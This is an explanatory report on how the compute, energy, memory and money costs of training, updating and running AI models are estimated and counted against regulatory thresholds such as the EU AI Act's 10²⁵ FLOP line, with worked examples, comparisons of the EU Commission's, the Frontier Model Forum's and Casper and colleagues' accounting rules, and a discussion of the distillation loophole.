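# Measuring what AI models cost to train, update and run, and using those costs as governance thresholds

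## Three costs and the units they are measured in

Training an AI model has a cost, as does each update, and each use adds a little more. People measure these costs in computation, energy, memory or money. Engineers use the figures to plan hardware and compare designs, and regulators and AI companies have begun to base rules on them. For example, a developer that uses a very large amount of computation for training may take on extra duties, and a customer may reject a model that costs too much to run. Such rules only work if the people applying them agree on which cost and which unit they mean.

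### How a language model learns and runs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, each of which sets how strongly one node in the model's network affects another. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. To predict the next token, it passes these numbers through the network layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and adding up the products. This calculation is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

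During training, the computer compares this prediction with the actual next token in the training text. In the backward pass, it then works through the layers in reverse, calculating how a small change to each weight would have altered the error. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing it with a forward pass alone.

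Developers train models in stages, as described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pre-training comes first. The developer trains the model on an enormous, varied body of data for weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to tell what a user wants. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training program rewards the good ones, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem.

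Inference means running the finished model. It uses only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. The model generates its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next pass, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use many times more tokens on the same question.

A hypothetical language model with 8 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, serves as an example here. It is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Its proportions are ordinary. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a real model of this size, which Swiss public institutions built and released with all its data and code. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the same two figures for Meta's Llama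 3 8B. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, pre-training such a model takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

### The cost of a model over its lifetime

The three costs add up in a simple way:

**lifetime cost = initial training + sum of all updates + (number of uses × cost per use)**

The first term covers everything up to the first release, including post-training. The second covers any later training. A developer who wants to add new data or skills can train the existing weights further (incremental retraining) or train a replacement from random weights on the old and new data together (full retraining). The replacement is best counted as a new model with its own first term, because it keeps none of the old weights.

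*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the Swiss model. About a year after its release, the project trained the existing 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio, followed by fresh post-training. If the example model were updated with the same number of tokens, the extra pre-training would take about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a little over a quarter of the original run.

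For the third term, suppose that each use involves 1,000 tokens, counting both the request and the answer. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so each use takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, a tiny fraction of the training run. Ten billion uses take 1.6 × 10²³ operations. This brings the lifetime total to about 1.07 × 10²⁴, of which initial training makes up two thirds. At 45 billion uses, running the model would have taken as many operations as its initial training. Whether training or use dominates therefore depends on how popular the model becomes, which nobody can determine from the model itself.

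Published versions of this sum differ in what they include. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) defines lifetime energy as training energy plus the energy of all inference, with no separate term for updates. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost of a single use as the direct cost of that use, plus an equal share of all earlier training and experimentation, plus a share of the cost of manufacturing the hardware. Multiplying that figure by the number of uses gives a lifetime sum that also includes experiments and manufacturing. Neither addition is minor. A developer may, for example, make many trial runs for every model it releases.

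Leaving out updates matters little if a model is trained only once, but many models are trained again after release. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recommendation systems, for which training cost matters a great deal because companies retrain them constantly as new data arrives. The cost of the initial run does not help predict this spending, which depends on how much new data the developer adds, how much old data it mixes back in so that the model forgets less, and how often it updates the model.

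Updates also affect the other terms. The new version of Apertus has an optional thinking mode and accepts inputs four times as long as its predecessor could. Both make more expensive uses possible, so the earlier cost per use may no longer be accurate. Strictly, the third term needs a separate entry for each version. Updates can also save money. Fernandez and colleagues point out that further training may extend a model's useful life and delay the need to retrain from scratch.

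### What each unit captures

The lifetime sum says nothing about units, and the choice of unit can change the answer.

**Operations.** A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of the kind that makes up a forward or backward pass. The count depends on the model and the data and hardly at all on the hardware, so a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can often reconstruct it afterwards. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Pre-training the example model in a week would take about 3,800 A100s at peak speed, and more in practice because chips do not sustain that speed.

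An operation count ignores everything a computer does apart from arithmetic. As Dehghani and colleagues explain, it leaves out the time and work needed to fetch data from memory, and whether operations can run in parallel or must run one after another. As a result, two models with equal counts can differ widely in speed.

**Energy.** Energy use, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours, matters for power grids and for estimating emissions, and it depends heavily on the hardware. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each chip's rated power by its rated speed and finds that a trillion 16-bit operations take 1.28 joules on an A100, from 2020, and 0.44 joules on a B200, from 2024. At those ratings, the example model's pre-training would take 256 megawatt-hours on A100s and 88 on B200s for the same arithmetic. These are idealised figures that cover the chips but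 not the servers and cooling around them.

The gap keeps widening, as the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Zheng and colleagues fit a similar trend to their own data. An energy figure therefore means little without the name of the chip. Newer chips do not always use less energy, however. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) includes cases in which a model needed less energy on Nvidia's older H100 than on the B200.

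Energy per operation can also vary on the same chip, because moving a number often takes more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit access to a chip's external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures come from an older generation of chips, but memory access still takes far more energy than calculation. One 64-bit access delivers four weights in 16-bit form. When the model is generating text for a single user, the chip performs about eight operations with those four weights before it has to fetch more. In training, the chip applies each weight to many tokens at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch it over more operations, so the same number of operations can use much less energy than in text generation for a single user.

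**Memory**, measured in bytes, determines whether a model fits on a given machine. The example model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights fill 16 gigabytes. Generating text takes more memory, because the computer also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation (the KV cache), and training takes more again. Unlike operations, joules and dollars, memory can't be added up over a model's lifetime, because it becomes free again when a job ends. The relevant figure is the largest amount in use at any one moment, so a million uses in succession need no more memory than one.

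A model can need a lot of memory while doing relatively few operations per token. Mixture-of-experts models divide much of their network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In Patel and Singh's table, Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but applies only 12.9 billion to any one token. It does about as much arithmetic per token as a fairly small model, but its weights still take up 93.4 gigabytes because any expert may be needed for the next token.

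Money is the only one of the four units that can include staff, data and hardware in a single figure, and it determines who can afford to take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the same number of operations can cost different amounts. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the purchase price of a given amount of chip speed falls by about 30% a year, or by half every two years, and two companies may pay different rates for the same operations on the same day.

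One unit can stand in for the others to a degree. Heim and Koessler argue that the number of training operations is proportional to what the computing costs, which is one reason they consider it suitable for regulation. That is a fair approximation for large training runs on similar chips at similar prices, but it fails when the models being compared have different designs. In one comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model looked worse than a standard one when they set quality against the number of parameters, and better when they set it against operations or speed. A developer can therefore mislead people with accurate figures by reporting only the unit that makes its model look best.

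### Budgets, thresholds and limits

People set three kinds of limit on these costs. A budget is the amount an organisation has set aside, such as a number of chip-hours for one training run. Exceeding it is a problem for the organisation but implies nothing about the model. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal or policy duties apply. An efficiency limit is the maximum cost, at a stated quality, at which someone will accept or release a model.

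High cost brings duties for the developer under a compute threshold, because it is a sign that the model may be very capable, but under an efficiency limit high cost is a defect and a reason to reject the model.

A threshold can be useful even if it measures danger imprecisely. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then basing the required safeguards on the results of that examination rather than on the operation count. An efficiency limit has no second stage to correct it, so the measurement matters more. It also needs the quality condition, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to supply a tiny model that does the job badly.

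Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10²⁴ training operations, a figure invented for illustration. The example model's initial run, at 7.2 × 10²³, stays below it. So does the total after one update of 4 trillion tokens, at 9.1 × 10²³, but a second update of the same size takes the total to 1.1 × 10²⁴. Whether the developer then has new duties depends on whether updates count toward the threshold. Suppose also that a hospital wants a model that reaches a certain score on its own test questions and runs within 20 gigabytes of memory. Instead of the training total, the hospital needs to know the score and whether the 4 gigabytes left after loading the weights are enough for the longest documents its staff will use.

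## Counting the operations in a training run

Developers and outside researchers estimate the number of operations in a training run either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, allow both methods.

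### Estimating from parameters and data

A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition.

The backward pass takes four, because the computer makes two calculations at each layer. Besides the effect of each weight on the error, it works out the effect of the layer's inputs, and hands that result to the layer before. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The two passes together take six operations, so the training compute C of a model with P parameters and D training tokens is:

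**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

The example model's total of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP comes from this formula: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²).

D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer had 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The factor of six can also change. If a developer freezes some of a model's weights, so that training doesn't change them, the computer can skip two of the six operations for those weights, according to *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

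### Long contexts and sparse models

The formula covers only the arithmetic that involves weights. Language models also use attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. The layer-by-layer formulas in Epoch AI's *Estimation* imply that each earlier token adds about four operations per layer for every unit of the model's width, which is the number of values that represent one token inside the network.

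Suppose the example model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is typical for its size. In a training text of 8,192 tokens, a token has, on average, half that many before it, and attention adds about 13% to the formula's count. In texts of 131,072 tokens, attention adds about 215%, so the formula would leave out about two thirds of the operations.

Developers usually use very long texts for only a small part of training, which limits the error in the simple formula. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and spent only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The estimate is about 6% lower.

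The European Commission accepts the formula for some "large" dense models, and calls a model large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. The example model would pass even with a context of a billion tokens, so this test rules out almost nothing. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite, compares a twelfth of the context with the model's width instead. By that test, the example model passes with a context of 8,192 tokens (a twelfth is about 683) and fails with 131,072 (a twelfth is about 10,900).

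For mixture-of-experts models, P should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token. Counting all 46.7 billion of Mixtral 8×7B's parameters, instead of the 12.9 billion active ones, would overstate its training compute by a factor of 3.6. The formula would understate the compute for some image models, because they apply the same weights repeatedly across a picture, so their operation count depends on the picture's size as well as the number of parameters.

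### Estimating from chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Training runs fall well short of this speed because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%, while Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

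One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, labelled Model H. Its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10²³, nearly as much as for the example model, which has eight times as many parameters. For the first formula to give the same answer, Model H would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any of the Commission's other examples. If its developer used 36 trillion, the highest number among those examples, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²³ and the utilisation comes out at 16%. The Commission's illustration could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three. Either the chips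 ran far below 50% utilisation, or they spent much of their time on work that the first formula leaves out, such as running a larger teacher model.

A developer planning a run can turn the formula round to find out how much chip time it needs. At 40% utilisation, the example model requires:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 506,000 H100-hours

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish the training run in three weeks. At 30% utilisation the same run takes 674,000 H100-hours, but the number of operations stays the same.

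### Why the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68.

Recomputation is one cause. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The example run would then involve 9.6 × 10²³ operations. The European Commission lets developers leave the extra operations out of their count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends leaving them out because recomputation saves memory without making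 the model more capable.

The first formula leaves out recomputation automatically, but a hardware estimate does so only if U counts useful work alone. In the example run with full recomputation, if the chips worked at 53% of their peak speed, the correct value of U would be 40%. A developer who entered 53% would overstate the total by a third.

Engineers usually avoid this mistake by calculating utilisation from how many tokens the cluster processes per second. But to convert tokens per second into a share of peak speed, they have to assume a number of operations per token, normally 6 × P. The hardware estimate is then the first formula rearranged, so agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right.

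Failed steps also use chip time. When a chip fails, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work since then, which adds to L but not to D. The effect is usually small. Hardware failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%.

Numerical precision matters more, because chips run faster when each number has fewer bits. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Someone who knew that the example model took 506,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but wrongly assumed 8-bit numbers, would estimate 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, double the true figure. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported a week of training on one chip but didn't state the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised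 matrix circuits. Those two unknowns alone could change the estimate fourfold.

If the utilisation estimate is wrong, the operation count is wrong by the same factor. If someone knows only the chips, the hours and the number format, the 20% to 60% range for utilisation leaves a threefold uncertainty in the count.

Which method is better depends on who is using it. Epoch AI, working from public information, prefers to count operations because it would otherwise have to guess the utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the formula more precise. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators. A cloud company can help confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long, whereas checking P and D means asking the developer for details it may regard as trade secrets. In an annex, they suggest calculating both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, which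 lies closer to the lower figure. For estimates of 7.2 × 10²³ and 9.6 × 10²³, it is 8.2 × 10²³.

### The Commission's rules near a threshold

The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

This margin matters only near a threshold. The example model is so far below the AI Act's main compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that even a 300% error would make no difference. Close to the threshold, a developer can follow the rule and still report a figure on the wrong side. If it reports 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure may be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

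The margin is also narrower than it may seem, because a developer that assumes 40% utilisation stays within it only if the real utilisation was between 28% and 52%. A company with good logs can easily estimate utilisation that closely, but it is hard for anyone reconstructing an old run. The 1.4-fold gap between methods is wider than the margin, so a developer near the threshold might be able to stay below it by choosing the method that gives the lower count. The main safeguard is to document the choice, so that an inspector can ask why the developer preferred one method and what the other would have given.

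The Frontier Model Forum sets a stricter standard, accepting approximations in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5%. The simple formula's error for Llama 3.1 405B would be slightly over that limit but well within the Commission's 30%.

The European Commission also requires developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Suppose a developer has enough H100 time for 6 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers. If it switches to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same chips can perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, which is over the threshold. If it instead uses the faster format to train the same model on the same data, it finishes in half the time and the count stays at 6 × 10²⁴.

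The Frontier Model Forum supports counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, and argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Equal counting also closes a loophole. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, a developer could halve its total by switching to 8-bit, even if the finished model were almost as good. However, a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach as developers move to lower precision. This weakens the link between operations and money, which Heim and Koessler consider useful for regulation.

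### Reinforcement learning

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D suits pre-training, where the model reads each token and the computer immediately uses it to adjust the weights. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write the text. It may attempt the same problem many times before a single weight update, and the training program may throw some of the attempts away. Each generated token adds the cost of a forward pass, so the count becomes:

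**C ≈ (6 × P × tokens trained on) + (2 × P × tokens generated)**

Suppose the example model attempts a million problems 16 times each and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, or 80 billion tokens. Generating them takes 1.28 × 10²¹ operations. Training on every attempt would add 3.84 × 10²¹, for a total of 5.1 × 10²¹, less than 1% of the operations used in pre-training.

Now suppose the program keeps only a quarter of the attempts, perhaps because the model always succeeds or always fails on many of the problems, so comparing its answers to those problems provides no training signal. Training then takes 0.96 × 10²¹ operations, and generation still takes 1.28 × 10²¹. Applying the pre-training formula to the tokens used for training would count less than half of the total operations.

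Erben and colleagues would include this generation in the total because the outputs depend on the current state of the model and are hard to reuse for another model. The European Commission treats private synthetic data similarly. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the operations used to generate all 100.

These stages are also harder to estimate in advance. The developer knows how many problems it has, but the length of the answers changes as the model learns, and long answers require many attention operations, which the simple formula omits. A hardware estimate covers text generation without needing a record of the tokens, but it needs a separate utilisation figure for generation, because chips usually run much further below their peak when generating text than when updating weights. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to all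 of post-training would therefore count too many operations. The European Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately when the number of chips changes, and the same approach works when utilisation changes.

### Estimating models whose developers publish nothing

Many companies keep the size of their models and training runs secret, so most public figures for leading models are outside estimates. Epoch AI produces the best-known set. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, a figure can come from the developer's report, either of the two formulas, the cost of training or the model's test scores.

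Epoch AI often has to fill gaps with assumptions. OpenAI had disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days of training on V100s. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and, given the company and the year, 16-bit numbers, and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For Mistral Large, it divided a known training cost by a cloud company's prices. The developer of Inflection-2.5 had said only that the model took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much, and so included it in the list of models at or above 10²⁵.

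When even these few details are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to compute across models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the score of the model in question. It takes the median of these results as its estimate. Models improve over time even at the same compute, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computation they use while answering.

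To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose training compute it already knew, leaving them out when fitting the curves. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Llama 3 model used 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the same as the example model, but the method estimated 3.5 × 10²³. Errors this large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Of the five test models that used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the method put two above that level, including one that used 6.3 × 10²⁴ and was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵.

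Epoch AI labels each entry with a 90% confidence range. A "confident" figure may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ operations therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Such estimates show how training runs have grown, but they can't settle whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold.

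Our World in Data reported in December that the largest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 1,300 times the figure for the example model. Epoch AI had earlier listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

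In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them considerably fewer, and that people generally overestimated its training compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

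Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied there that the news had lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 8-bit numbers but now thought 16-bit more likely, along with lower utilisation, a smaller model and less data per parameter. Nesov now guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which the first formula converts to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the old figure. Nesov added that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still have used more than 10²⁶.

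## Deciding what belongs in the total, and checking it

Two developers can apply the same formula correctly and still report very different totals because they disagree about which work belongs to the model. Besides the final training run, a developer may use other models to write training data, train models solely to score answers, abandon versions that turn out badly, and test the ones it keeps.

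Three published sets of rules treat this work differently. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief counts the operations that went into the final model itself. The European Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. The first sets the broadest count of the three, covering everything the developer spends on the way to the final system. The paper would exempt openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Its other principles allow reasonable estimates and call for itemised reports, separate thresholds for money and compute, and regular updates.

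### The rules item by item

Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
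|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Count, unless the data is public | Count, unless the data was already open |
| Generated samples that the developer discards | Not mentioned | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out, by implication | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher was already open |
| Training a reward model | Leave out, by implication | Leave out | Count |
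| Failed branches and versions | Leave out | Leave out, if they only taught the staff something | Count |
| Exploratory research | Not mentioned | Leave out | Unclear: explain in the report |
| Merged weights | Count all, if the developer trains the merged model further | Count all | Count, except open weights |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Safety testing | Not mentioned | Leave out | Leave out, if its only purpose is to reduce risk |
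| Safety training | No exemption | Count | Leave out, if it adds no capability |
| Open resources | Not mentioned | Leave out public synthetic data, but count open weights | Leave out, except the developer's own recent releases |

The entries marked "by implication" follow from the Forum's definition of a model, under which separately trained parts count as one model only if the developer also trains them together. Developers don't normally train a teacher and its student together.

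Casper and colleagues make their own comparison, but they wrote before the Commission had finished and used its consultation draft, which they credit with counting teacher models. The final text leaves out the training of teachers and counts only the work of generating non-public data, so their comparison is out of date on the point they consider most important.

The Commission also counts operations in two ways. The count in the table applies to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. For the lower figure of 10²³, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights. A developer may need both totals for the same model.

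### Generated data, failed versions and merged models

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to private data, which developers know they generated.

Researchers with no legal duty to report sometimes count discarded samples too. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods on equal budgets. The token budget covers every token the model generates in training, including those in groups of answers that the program discards. The researchers leave evaluation out of their measure of training time, as the Commission leaves it out of training compute.

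Erben and colleagues would count less of the computation used to generate data. They would let a developer leave out any computation that neither changes the final model's weights nor produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Generating text with a separate teacher model would not count, because other developers could train on that text too. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

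By the same test, the total does include the practice games of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹, so a count restricted to training would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

Failed versions can also make up a large share of the total. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes a project to train small models that check whether AI agents follow written rules. The researchers estimate that the whole project used two or three times the compute they had listed, once preliminary experiments, unreported tests and abandoned designs are included. At that ratio, the example model's 7.2 × 10²³ operations would become 1.4 to 2.2 × 10²⁴. The project's runs took hours rather than weeks, and the ratio may be quite different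 for a large model, where each failed attempt costs much more.

Casper and colleagues want to count discarded branches because a developer could otherwise hide a substantial part of its work from the regulator. Erben and colleagues would leave them out because they see failed experiments as adding to general knowledge, much as published research does, rather than to one model.

Methods differ in how they count merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule gives a total of 10²⁶, plus any later training. The Forum's rule gives the same total if the developer trains the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, here 10²⁵, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by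 joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

### One distilled model, three totals

Suppose that the developer of the example model first trains a dense teacher with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens of text, at two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

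The developer throws away half of this text and keeps the rest private. The half it keeps makes up 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens that the example model, now the student, trains on.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens | 0 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
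| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| **Total** | **7.2 × 10²³** | **1.5 × 10²⁴** | **2.0 × 10²⁵** |

The largest total is 27 times the smallest, and only the broadest rule puts the student above 10²⁵. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, so the Forum's column assumes that a developer would leave it out.

Casper and colleagues call this gap the distillation loophole. A developer can use most of its compute to train a teacher model, then report only the smaller amount used to train the student. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and the $6 million leaves out R1's training.

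The loophole matters most when the developer never releases the teacher. A teacher sold in the EU has its own total of 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the developer has separate duties for it. An unreleased teacher may still pass on much of its ability through a student whose counted total is small.

Some lawyers think the Commission has already dealt with part of the problem. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it did. This seems to conflict with the Commission's annex, which says developers need not include the training of parent models used in distillation. But the Commission also treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A compressed version of a company's own model might then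 have the same duties as the original without needing its own total. It is less clear that this covers a student like the example model, which starts from random weights and has its own large pre-training run.

The totals also change with facts that have no effect on the student. If the developer publishes the generated text, the Commission's total falls to 7.2 × 10²³. If the teacher is an open model that another organisation had already released, the total under Casper and colleagues' rule falls to 1.5 × 10²⁴, because the developer counts generating the text but not training the teacher. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the six months before the project began, to stop developers from releasing half-finished models just to exempt them.

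Their rule also has a gap, because a developer that pays to use another company's closed model apparently doesn't have to count the compute used to train it. The developer must count the compute behind its purchases, estimating it from the price if necessary, but the principle covers only what the developer itself incurs. Two identical student models could therefore have totals of 2.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁴, depending on whether the developer trained the teacher model or rented it.

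### What a sum of two stages leaves out

In a 2025 article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raises three issues with the common practice of adding up only pre-training and post-training compute. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so this sum covered almost everything that mattered. Developers now rely on methods that this sum misses or undervalues.

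Some of these methods fall outside the two stages. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, although Epoch AI considers that an extreme case. Reward models can also require a lot of compute, because a developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI researchers credited a strong reward model and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

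Equal amounts of compute don't bring equal gains. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question. Epoch AI estimates that using the extra training compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

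Finally, a model can do more when it has tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software, without adding any training compute.

Better accounting can solve only some of these problems. The Commission's rule would count the compute used to generate synthetic data for a model like phi-4, if the developer kept that data private, but not the compute used to train reward models or teacher models. The rule proposed by Casper and colleagues would count all three. No inclusion rule can account for tools that a developer adds after training. Nor can it account for some operations being more valuable than others, because every rule here counts them equally.

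Epoch AI's own estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out synthetic data, so a regulator shouldn't compare them directly with totals under the Commission's broader rule. In the distillation example, Epoch AI's method would give 7.2 × 10²³, less than half of the Commission's figure, even if every input were known exactly.

### Reasons for counting less

If narrow rules miss so much, a regulator might simply adopt the broadest one. There are several arguments against this.

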